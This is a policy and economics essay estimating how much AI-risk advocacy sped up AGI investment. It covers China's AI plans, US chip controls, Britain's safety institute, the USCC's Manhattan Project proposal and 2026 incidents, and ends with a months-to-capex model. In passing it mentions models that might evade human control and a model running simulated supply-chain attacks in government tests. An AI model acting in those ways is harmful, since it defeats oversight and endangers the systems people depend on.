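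In the scheme's terms, the plan cites rival states and mainly funds development. It also calls for safety testing, ethical rules and penalties for misusing data, but these are meant to accompany rapid growth and don't limit how capable a system may become.

Risk arguments had reached China by then. Ding describes a 2017 book from the research institute of Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, which discussed the Asilomar AI Principles in detail. Researchers and others had drawn up these principles at a conference in California that year, and several concern the dangers of very advanced AI. The book responded by calling for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, rather than for more funding. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

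Risk arguments could still have had an indirect effect on both countries' plans, since Tallinn and others who worried about AI had helped DeepMind in its early years. How much credit they deserve for AlphaGo depends on whether others would have given the same help in their place. Google had owned the company for two years by the time of the match.

### Targets are not budgets

The largest numbers in the Chinese plan are targets for the size of the core AI industry, not for government spending. The industry is meant to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030. Ding explains that these figures refer to gross output, meaning everything the industry sells, to other businesses as well as to final customers. One market research firm put that output at about 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the first target implied a tenfold increase in three years.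 If private companies grew fast enough, the target could be met without any government spending.

The plan gives no total for public spending. Officials are to use existing funds where they can, and the market is expected to play the dominant role in financing. Ding reports that the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. He puts the Chinese state's actual investment in start-ups of all kinds, through funds run by local governments and state companies, at more than $1 billion. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest that announced funding can far exceed the money actually invested.

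Even some of the megaproject's funding may have been existing spending under a new name. Ding mentions a "cynical take" that such programmes repackage work the science ministry and other agencies already fund. People similarly relabelled existing South Korean projects as AI. After a dramatic demonstration, the "AI" label helps projects attract funding, so official totals for AI will rise faster than the amount of AI research.

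Most of what the Chinese plan describes isn't AGI investment either. It covers self-driving cars, computer analysis of evidence in court, care for the elderly and robots for polar exploration. One passage on basic research does describe future machines whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", as part of systems that combine people and computers. That ambition has no budget of its own and is listed alongside speech recognition and better sensors. Foreign readers focused more on the promise of world leadership by 2030, which some soon described as a Sputnik moment for Washington.

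## Government decisions from ChatGPT to 2026

Soon after the 2017 plan came out, American politicians and defence contractors began to worry about losing an AI race with China. ChatGPT then convinced many officials that AGI might be only a few years away, and in 2023 governments started to pay attention to people who had long warned about it. Commentators have since credited those warnings with more government spending on AGI, more government money for safety research, and slower development.

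The table lists the main decisions from 2022 to 2026. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress but can't fund anything itself. Stargate is a private venture, but President Trump announced it at the White House and promised to help it get electricity.

| Date | Decision | Reason in the official text | What it funded or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US chip export controls | China's use of advanced chips in weapons and human rights abuses | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines |
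| April 2023 | UK Foundation Model Taskforce | Safe AI, economic growth and British capability | £100 million |
| July 2023 | China's interim rules on generative AI | Development and security together | Rules for public chatbots, looser than the April draft |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order on AI | AI's benefits, and dangers from fraud to weapons | Makers of the largest models had to report their safety tests |
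| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Cooperation on safety, with no limits on training |
| November 2024 | USCC recommendation | Competition with China | Proposed long-term contracts for AGI |
| 21 January 2025 | Stargate | American leadership, jobs and security | Up to $500 billion of private money |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | A race for "global dominance" | Fewer rules, faster building permits and more government purchases of AI |
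| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | A technology race and faster science | Federal data and supercomputers for scientific AI |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Self-policing by the companies | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |

Catastrophe is prominent only in government texts from late 2023. The Bletchley Declaration mentions it directly, and the US executive order issued the same week covered models that might help someone make biological weapons or might evade human control. Neither document funded AI companies to build more powerful systems. Governments cited fear of catastrophe as a reason for testing and reporting, but when they supported AI development, they usually cited economic growth or competition with another country, notably China. Some of the officials involved had worked on both safety policy and support for development.

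### Chip controls and the people behind them

The Biden administration announced its chip controls 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot can't have caused them. Three weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was talking about a rival state, and so was the Commerce Department when it justified the controls.

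Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that concern about AGI also played a part. It cites a WIRED magazine report that traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research centre, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran. The others included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

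Matheny was familiar with risk arguments and helped to prepare the controls, but that doesn't show that those arguments decided the matter. Many people wanted the controls for ordinary military reasons. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter limits on exports of chip-making equipment. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, so its members were not trying to slow the technology down at home.

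The controls at first had less effect than either side expected. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the early impact was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By 2025 the shortage of advanced chips was more serious and may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

The restrictions also gave China a reason to spend more. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of its annual report that covers AI, says they helped spur "significant additional spending" on Chinese chips. In May 2024 the third phase of China's national chip fund raised $47.5 billion. An earlier estimate put all state-led investment in the industry since 2014 at more than $150 billion.

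The controls can explain only part of that $47.5 billion. China had launched the first two phases of the fund in 2014 and 2019, so a third was about due, and the controls are more likely to have affected its size than to have caused it. Also, most of the new Chinese chip factories due to open between 2022 and 2026 were meant to make older types of chip, which are used in cars and household appliances as well as weapons. If risk arguments helped cause the controls, those arguments slowed some Chinese AI labs and raised Chinese spending on chips, but nobody knows by how much.

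### Britain's £100 million

Britain is the best example of a government changing how it spent AI money after hearing warnings. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The announcement said the taskforce would help the country "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own AI capabilities, and compared the taskforce to the one that had bought vaccines during the pandemic.

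That same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official summary mentioned existential threats. In June the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, which then became a body for testing other developers' models for dangerous abilities. In November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

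ChatGPT probably explains the timing of the money. Risk writing had been available in Britain for years, much of it from Oxford, without persuading a prime minister to set up anything similar. But ChatGPT doesn't explain why a taskforce that was supposed to help Britain build and adopt AI ended up studying its dangers. Hogarth's appointment and the meeting in May are consistent with the view that risk advocates and the heads of the labs changed its purpose. Without them, some of the £100 million would probably have gone into British models or into using AI in public services. If so, the warnings reduced government spending on AI development by less than £100 million.

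Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the government also tripled the budget for a national AI computing service to £300 million, partly so that researchers could test advanced models for safety. Ministers had planned the service before they planned the summit, and most of its users do research other than safety testing. But the summit was a convenient occasion to announce more computing power, so arguments about AI risk may have led to some of the extra £200 million.

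Both sums were small compared with private investment. At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was about 1% of the $10 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI in January.

The institute has outlasted the political mood that produced it. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In September 2026, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported on the institute's pre-release tests of an OpenAI model. But testing a model doesn't stop a company from building it, and the government's AI update that month listed no bill to regulate the most powerful systems.

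The American executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring companies to report to the government, but it didn't limit how much they could spend or how large a model they could train. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so it had little time to raise or lower investment.

### China after ChatGPT

Singer and Sheehan describe the two years before ChatGPT as a period of crackdowns, when the Chinese government thought the country's AI was strong enough to survive strict control. ChatGPT showed Chinese officials that American companies had moved ahead in a kind of AI that the planners of 2017 had barely considered.

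In April 2023, China's internet regulator published strict draft rules requiring AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and of everything their models produced, which no company could have done. Scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final rules in July were looser. The state's main economic planning agency signed them second, after the internet regulator, a sign of the planning agency's growing influence. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, summed up the new attitude in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

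A capability demonstration seems to have changed government policy here, but China's weak economy would also have pushed officials in the same direction. Growth had dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Singer and Sheehan treat the technological and economic shocks as joint causes. They argue that the government relaxes its control over technology when it feels weak and tightens it when it feels strong.

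China's public investment in computing is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. The government made a programme of data centres in western China national policy in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. USCC reports that by June 2024 the state had put about $6.2 billion into the programme, with more than $28.4 billion from other sources. In October 2023 the government set a target of raising the country's computing power by about half by 2025, which could be a response to ChatGPT, to the chip controls or to both.

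DeepSeek's R1 raised officials' confidence. After its release in January 2025, local governments and state companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models, even though venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Officials were paying to use AI in hospitals, hotels and government offices, so little of this spending counts as AGI investment.

Risk arguments also reached Chinese officials in these years. Chinese representatives attended the Bletchley summit, and in July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. In early 2025 Chinese experts launched an association that describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, apparently with government support. At about the same time, 16 companies made safety commitments similar to those companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before.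 In China, as in Britain, the warnings led to safety organizations and commitments, and Singer and Sheehan do not report that the warnings increased funding for AGI.

### How a warning became a reason to race

Ideas from the risk literature helped make a case in Washington for building AGI quickly. According to Transformer, three of them became popular among officials after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". That phrase comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead large enough to dominate the world. Bostrom used it to explain why a fast and careless race would be dangerous. An official who accepted the premise but thought China would race anyway could conclude that the United States needed to win.

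Some people who worried about AI risk drew that conclusion themselves. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they needed. He credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a research institute that advises the government. Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Moskovitz funds work on catastrophic risks, gave money to RAND and CSET. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

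Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. This makes its account of the foundation's role more believable, since a publication has little to gain from embarrassing its funder. The article is less neutral about the race itself, because it summarises a research paper that the article's author and editor helped to write, and one of their co-authors calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

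The article has better evidence about the companies, which were citing competition with China in their appeals to government well before ChatGPT. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

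Companies also used competition with China as an argument against rules proposed by people worried about AI risk. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one about the copyright of training data.

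It is harder to show that this lobbying brought in government money for AGI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after defence companies had spent years warning about China. The 2024 request was less than 1% of the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that year, and was mostly for military uses of AI. Lobbying may have mattered more by preventing rules that would have reduced private spending. That effect depends on how much the rules would have reduced it, and a requirement to test models would have cost far less than training them.

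The companies didn't agree on what winning required either. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and wanted to sell American technology everywhere. Nvidia's view gained influence under Trump. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, thought America would win if the rest of the world ran on its technology. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the same reasoning. An administration that doubted AGI was near could therefore support building data centres as strongly as one that feared it.

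Transformer points out that the Chinese government's main AI programme, AI+, never mentions AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Defenders of the race story can reply that these public plans reveal little about what China's leaders intend, since a government with a secret AGI programme would presumably write much the same. Singer and Sheehan report that officials have screened DeepSeek's investors and that some of its employees have reportedly given up their passports, so the state clearly thinks the company matters to national security. But protecting a successful company is much cheaper than funding an AGI programme, and the government hasn't gathered the country's scarce AI chips in one place, as such a programme would need.

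Whether the race is real makes less difference here than whether American officials believed in it, because a mistaken belief can raise spending too.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The USCC went further than any other official body. In November 2024, the first recommendation in its technology chapter was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first. The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, but then set a much harder target by adding that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

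This recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. The essay was known around Washington by then, and Ivanka Trump, who held no office, had recommended it on social media that September. The commission's comparison sounds similar to Aschenbrenner's argument, as The Free Press describes it, that AGI was the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb.

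The documents give little support to the idea that the commission took its comparison with the Manhattan Project from Aschenbrenner. The chapter drew on a hearing, *USCC's Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition (2024)*, which the commission held on 1 February 2024, four months before his essay appeared. In written testimony, a witness from CSET discussed Chinese investment, institutions and rules. The commissioners could have read the essay before November, but the comparison wasn't new, since Altman had used it with intelligence officials seven years earlier.

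The commission's own evidence about China does little to show that there was an emergency. Its chapter says that the United States leads in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It quotes the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, as saying in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the almost 800-page annual report mentions AGI only where it recommends the American programme.

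The chapter presents AlphaGo and ChatGPT as shocks to China rather than as reasons for America to act. The commission relies on Kai-Fu Lee's recollections for the claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment". It also calls OpenAI's chatbot "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which suggests that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the text.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He had advised his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time. He asked for a crash programme even though his own commission was reporting an American lead, because he didn't trust the lead to last, or the intelligence agencies to notice in time if it disappeared.

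Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI. He replied that most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". He addressed who would own AGI but not whether anyone could control it. Musk had reasoned similarly when he funded OpenAI to compete with DeepMind, but Musk started from the danger, whereas Kuiken mentioned it only when asked.

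Some companies stood to gain from the recommendation. Helberg, who co-chaired the February hearing, advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, and the recommended contracts would have gone to AI and data-centre companies. That is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that a company asked for the programme. Lobbying is plausible and Aschenbrenner's influence is possible, but Kuiken's expectation of a Chinese surprise is the best supported of the three possible sources, because he described it himself.

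Congress didn't create the programme in the following year. In November 2025 Trump compared a new project, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". He ordered the Department of Energy to combine government data and supercomputers so that AI could speed up research in fields such as energy, medicine and materials. The order depended on Congress for money, and speeding up such research is at most a small part of an effort to build AGI.

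### Incidents, an accord and no brakes

In 2026 officials had events as well as predictions to consider. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, and by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace. If officials had been waiting for proof that powerful AI was dangerous, these events should have changed what they did.

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the July break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Mythos Preview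 came early enough to have prompted the investigation, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

Relations with China changed more. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks stalled. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on what it called "Super Intelligence". Such a channel is easier to justify after incidents have occurred, but the two governments had already been considering talks for a while. Transformer mentioned reports earlier in the year that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, might lead them. Bessent had not come to favor caution, and had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

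Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

This response was modest compared with what came before. In July 2023 seven AI companies had already promised the Biden White House that they would let outsiders test their models, and Biden's order that October made some reporting compulsory. American officials therefore placed stricter duties on AI companies in 2023, when they had mostly warnings, than in 2026, when they had real incidents. The obvious explanation is the change of president, which means that warnings and incidents determine policy only when the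 government is willing to act on them.

In mid-September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that he saw AI mainly as a national security matter.

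New York has gone further than the federal government. Its RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers have to register from November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed it in June 2025, ten months before Mythos Preview, so warnings led to binding rules without the influence of the events of 2026.

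None of these measures limits how much a company may spend on AI or how large a model it may train. The year's delays in training and releases came from the companies themselves. The outside auditor the accord requires costs far less than a data centre.

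## Estimating how much risk advocacy added

Warnings brought little government money to AGI, and few investors in the later boom seem to have been motivated by them. If AI risk advocacy added a lot to AGI investment, it probably did so earlier, by helping to start the labs whose products later attracted investment. Estimating that effect requires guessing how likely it is that the labs depended on the advocacy and how long someone else would have taken to do the same work.

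### Published judgements

Most people who have judged the effect give no number. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI ranks his influence but doesn't estimate its size. Torres argues in Salon that there would probably be no race today without the "doomers", but doesn't say when one would have started. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, thinks that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI was the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy repeated this view in an interview without endorsing it, though he thought the movement had given the possibility too little attention.

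Yudkowsky agrees with Altman that OpenAI's launch mattered enormously, and once wrote that it "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In the *Full Transcript* of his 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, the hosts ask whether the money pouring into AI scares him. He replies, "alarm bells went off for me in 2015", the year OpenAI started, and says he is now seeing what he feared then. He gives no number either. He was also judging harm to humanity, which could be large even if OpenAI had attracted no extra investment.

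People on forums devoted to AI risk have been more willing to give figures. One participant in a 2023 debate thought the movement had brought AGI about five years closer. Another thought AGI would have come less than four years later without the movement, even if the movement had started serious work on AGI ten years early. This participant reasoned that demand from video games would have funded much the same chips, and somebody would eventually have tried large models on them. In a later discussion, a commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the AI of 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind, because people were already familiar with computers that beat humans at chess and with predictions of superhuman machines.

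Others in these debates object that a technology can be feasible for a long time before anyone wants it. One gives the example of solar power, which languished in the 1970s and 1980s.

The most detailed published estimates concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses human ratings. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

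In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, a critic of the work, estimated that ChatGPT accounted for about $10 billion of AI investment. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and thought about half of it could vary from year to year. If products caused half of that variation, they accounted for $50–125 billion, so $10 billion seemed modest for ChatGPT, the most famous product. He raised his estimate by 50% after reading that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

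Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion but thought it made little difference to when AGI would arrive. He guessed that AGI would come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka expected a larger effect because he thought money aimed directly at AGI mattered three to five times as much as other AI spending.

Both men were writing in early 2023, before the technology giants' capital spending rose sharply, so they may have underestimated how much money would follow. Each also had a position to defend. Almost all these figures concern the arrival of AGI or the state of the technology, and none is a direct estimate of how much risk advocacy affected investment.

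### Who else would have built it

One way to judge replaceability is to look at the many pieces of work that didn't originate in worry about AI. Google started its deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a paper mainly about translation. Alec Radford then trained a transformer to predict text at OpenAI, and Christiano says this had nothing to do with alignment. But Radford's work is less independent of worry about AI than Google's, because risk-motivated donations helped fund OpenAI.

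The ideas were therefore available, but someone still had to decide to build much larger models. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost $12 million for the final training run, or about $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Google and DeepMind could easily have afforded it, and they had the engineers. Cottier thinks they held back because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow.

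Cottier estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its results, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later. He is 90% confident that the delay would have been between one and 18 months. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) explains why the delay is hard to narrow down. DeepMind was apparently already working on forerunners of its Gopher model when GPT-3 appeared, which suggests a short delay. But GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than the trend in training compute would have predicted, which suggests a longer one. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told Cottier that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push" at DeepMind.

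Other companies' response times show how quickly companies copy a success, but they are much weaker evidence of which company would have taken the risk of going first. DeepMind had trained Gopher within seven months of GPT-3's publication, the South Korean company Naver announced a comparable model after a year, and Meta took 23 months to finish a deliberate copy. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. None of these companies needed to fear AI in order to compete, but all of them could see that OpenAI's approach had worked.

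Falling costs make a very long wait unlikely, though. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI's had cost two years earlier. If costs had kept falling, a medium-sized company could soon have tried training a model of that size without strong evidence that it would work.

### How long a public chatbot would have waited

GPT-3 impressed specialists, but the rush to compete began with ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too* reports him saying that the product still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. He compared OpenAI's success to YouTube's, which surprised Google while Google was working on video search.

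Pichai had a reason to make the gap sound small. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, his interviewer had just reminded him that a little company had overtaken the "absolute leader in AI". Google had announced its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021 and still hadn't opened it to everyone eighteen months later, so "a few months" may be an underestimate. Google released a chatbot called Bard in March 2023, but only after ChatGPT had caused panic at the company, so that date doesn't show when Google would have released one otherwise.

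Without ChatGPT, a start-up might have released a popular general chatbot before Google did. Two engineers who had worked on LaMDA left Google to found Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional and famous people, and the service was already public when ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's Claude is weaker evidence that someone else would have built such a chatbot without risk advocacy, because much of the company's funding came from people concerned about AI risk. Overall, a delay of three months to a year seems plausible.

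How long a replacement would have taken also depends on whether a chatbot could succeed without RLHF, which Christiano and others developed as a safety technique. Christiano thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked almost as well, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that other methods would have struggled to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things. One user who had tested an earlier OpenAI model, trained without full RLHF, found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. Others attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient interface. If Habryka is right, risk advocacy contributed to ChatGPT as well as to OpenAI, and a replacement would have taken longer.

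### Adding up five channels

A simple model combines these guesses. For each channel through which risk writing might have increased investment, *p* is the chance that the step depended on the writing. *d* is the number of months by which the step, if it did depend on the writing, brought forward the surge in AGI investment. *d* already allows for replacement, so it is zero if someone else would have done the same thing at the same time. Then

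expected advance = sum of *p* × *d* over all channels

The inputs below are illustrative and show what different opinions imply. Each cell gives *p* × *d* and the result in months.

| Channel | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's early money | 10% × 1 = 0.1 | 30% × 4 = 1.2 | 50% × 10 = 5.0 |
| OpenAI's founding | 30% × 2 = 0.6 | 50% × 8 = 4.0 | 80% × 20 = 16.0 |
| Anthropic's founding | 20% × 0.5 = 0.1 | 50% × 1 = 0.5 | 80% × 2.5 = 2.0 |
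| Later essays | 0 | 20% × 1 = 0.2 | 40% × 1 = 0.4 |
| State programmes | 0 | 10% × 1 = 0.1 | 30% × 2 = 0.6 |
| **Expected advance** | **0.8 months** | **6.0 months** | **24.0 months** |

OpenAI's founding accounts for at least two-thirds of the total in every case. Its middle *p* is 50% because in private emails Musk gave danger as a reason for acting, but he also wanted to beat Google, and his co-founders wanted to build AGI. The eight-month estimate is Cottier's six months for GPT-3 plus only two for the chatbot, since a rival could have worked on both at once. The high estimate of 20 months is slightly above the top of Cottier's range because he considered only what would have happened without OpenAI's publications, whereas without OpenAI its earlier models wouldn't have existed either.

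The case for a high *p* is fairly good for DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby told the magazine Persuasion that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on AI safety, so concern about the danger predated the company. DT Next's *DoomsdAI* goes further and credits Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel with some of Google's AI success. But DeepMind followed OpenAI in large language models, so its early funding probably had less effect on when the surge began.

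Anthropic's *d* is small because the surge began with a rival's product. The model may understate Anthropic's effect, since it measures only how much earlier the money came, not any increase in the eventual size of the boom. The last two channels are small because most of the money that followed Aschenbrenner's essay went into existing shares, and governments that cited catastrophic risk mostly funded testing.

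The total is much more sensitive to OpenAI's *d* than to anything else. Raising it from 8 to 20 months in the middle case would double the total to 12 months. Even with the high figures for every other channel, the total would reach the forum participant's five years only if OpenAI's founding had depended entirely on risk writing and nobody could have filled its place for more than four years.

### The channels overlap

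Simple addition treats the channels as separate, but Musk backed OpenAI partly to counter DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Overlap raises the sum in one way and lowers it in another. Suppose there was an even chance that OpenAI would never have started without DeepMind. In the middle case, the total chance that OpenAI depended on risk writing, directly or through DeepMind, then rises from 50% to 57.5%, which adds 0.6 months.

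But if neither lab had existed, other companies could have made up for both losses at the same time. The delay might then have been eight months, rather than the twelve that simple addition gives. On these assumptions there is a 22.5% chance that both labs depended on risk writing, so the correction removes 0.9 months. The combined estimate for the two labs is 4.9 months, compared with 5.2 by simple addition. Other assumptions would give a larger difference, but the uncertainty about OpenAI's *d* matters far more.

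### Turning months into money

The combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was about $416 billion in 2025, and the midpoint of their October forecasts for 2026 is $730 billion. Spending is therefore growing by a factor of about 1.75 a year, or √1.75 ≈ 1.32 in six months. If the whole surge had started six months later, 2026 spending would have been

$730 billion ÷ 1.32 ≈ $550 billion

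The six-month advance in the middle case therefore accounts for about $180 billion, or 25% of the year's spending. Risk-motivated backers provided almost none of that money. Their own contributions could have such a large effect only because they came early, and only if nobody else would have provided the same early funding.

The same calculation gives about $30 billion for the low case and $490 billion for the high case. In the high case, the four companies would now be spending roughly what they spent in 2024.

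These amounts overstate AGI investment because they count all of the companies' capital spending. The leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so the middle figure for AGI alone is probably below $90 billion.

The $180 billion also represents a change in timing. If spending eventually levels off at $1 trillion a year, it will do so with or without the advance, and the yearly difference will then be zero. Total spending up to any given date will still be higher, because the companies will have started earlier. If the boom ends in a crash, starting it earlier would probably bring the crash earlier too, and for a while the companies could be spending less than they otherwise would have.

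The difference might disappear sooner if a late start had led to faster growth. Companies that began building large models in 2022 would have had cheaper chips and better software than OpenAI had in 2020, so they could have caught up quickly. The effect could last longer than in the model if labs that openly aimed at AGI persuaded investors to accept an ambition that Google or Meta would never have announced. That change in attitudes may be the best argument for Habryka and others who expect a large effect, but nobody has found a way to measure it.

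### Subtracting what advocacy slowed down

Risk advocacy also gave some people reasons to delay publishing. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thinks that both labs waited partly because they didn't want many people to have access to a powerful model, and that the delays probably slowed the spread of similar models.

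OpenAI's *d* already includes the lab's caution, because it compares the actual publication date with a world without OpenAI. The four-month delay therefore needs subtracting from the middle estimate only in the cases where OpenAI would have existed without risk writing, since the same lab might then have published earlier. Suppose worry about misuse and other dangers caused half of the delay, or two months, and those two months carried through in full to the investment surge. The middle case gives a 50% chance that OpenAI would have existed anyway, so the expected slowdown is one month.

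| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advance | 0.8 months | 6.0 months | 24.0 months |
| Slowdown from OpenAI's caution | 1.4 months | 1.0 month | 0.4 months |
| Net advance | −0.6 months | 5.0 months | 23.6 months |
| Net effect on 2026 capex | −$20 billion | +$150 billion | +$490 billion |

In the low case, risk advocacy reduced investment on net. If OpenAI would probably have existed without risk writing, and others could have replaced it quickly, the writing mainly made the lab more cautious. Someone who thinks market forces made AGI inevitable therefore has reason to think advocacy may have slightly reduced investment.

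Other slowing effects are harder to measure in months. The American chip controls had both slowing and accelerating effects, and the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 came too late to change most of that year's construction. DT Next's profile of Yudkowsky concludes that none of his followers' work at his institute or at companies such as OpenAI and Google slowed AI progress. But some talented researchers who might otherwise have worked on making AI more capable took up safety work, and nobody has counted them or estimated how much sooner the boom would have come with their help.
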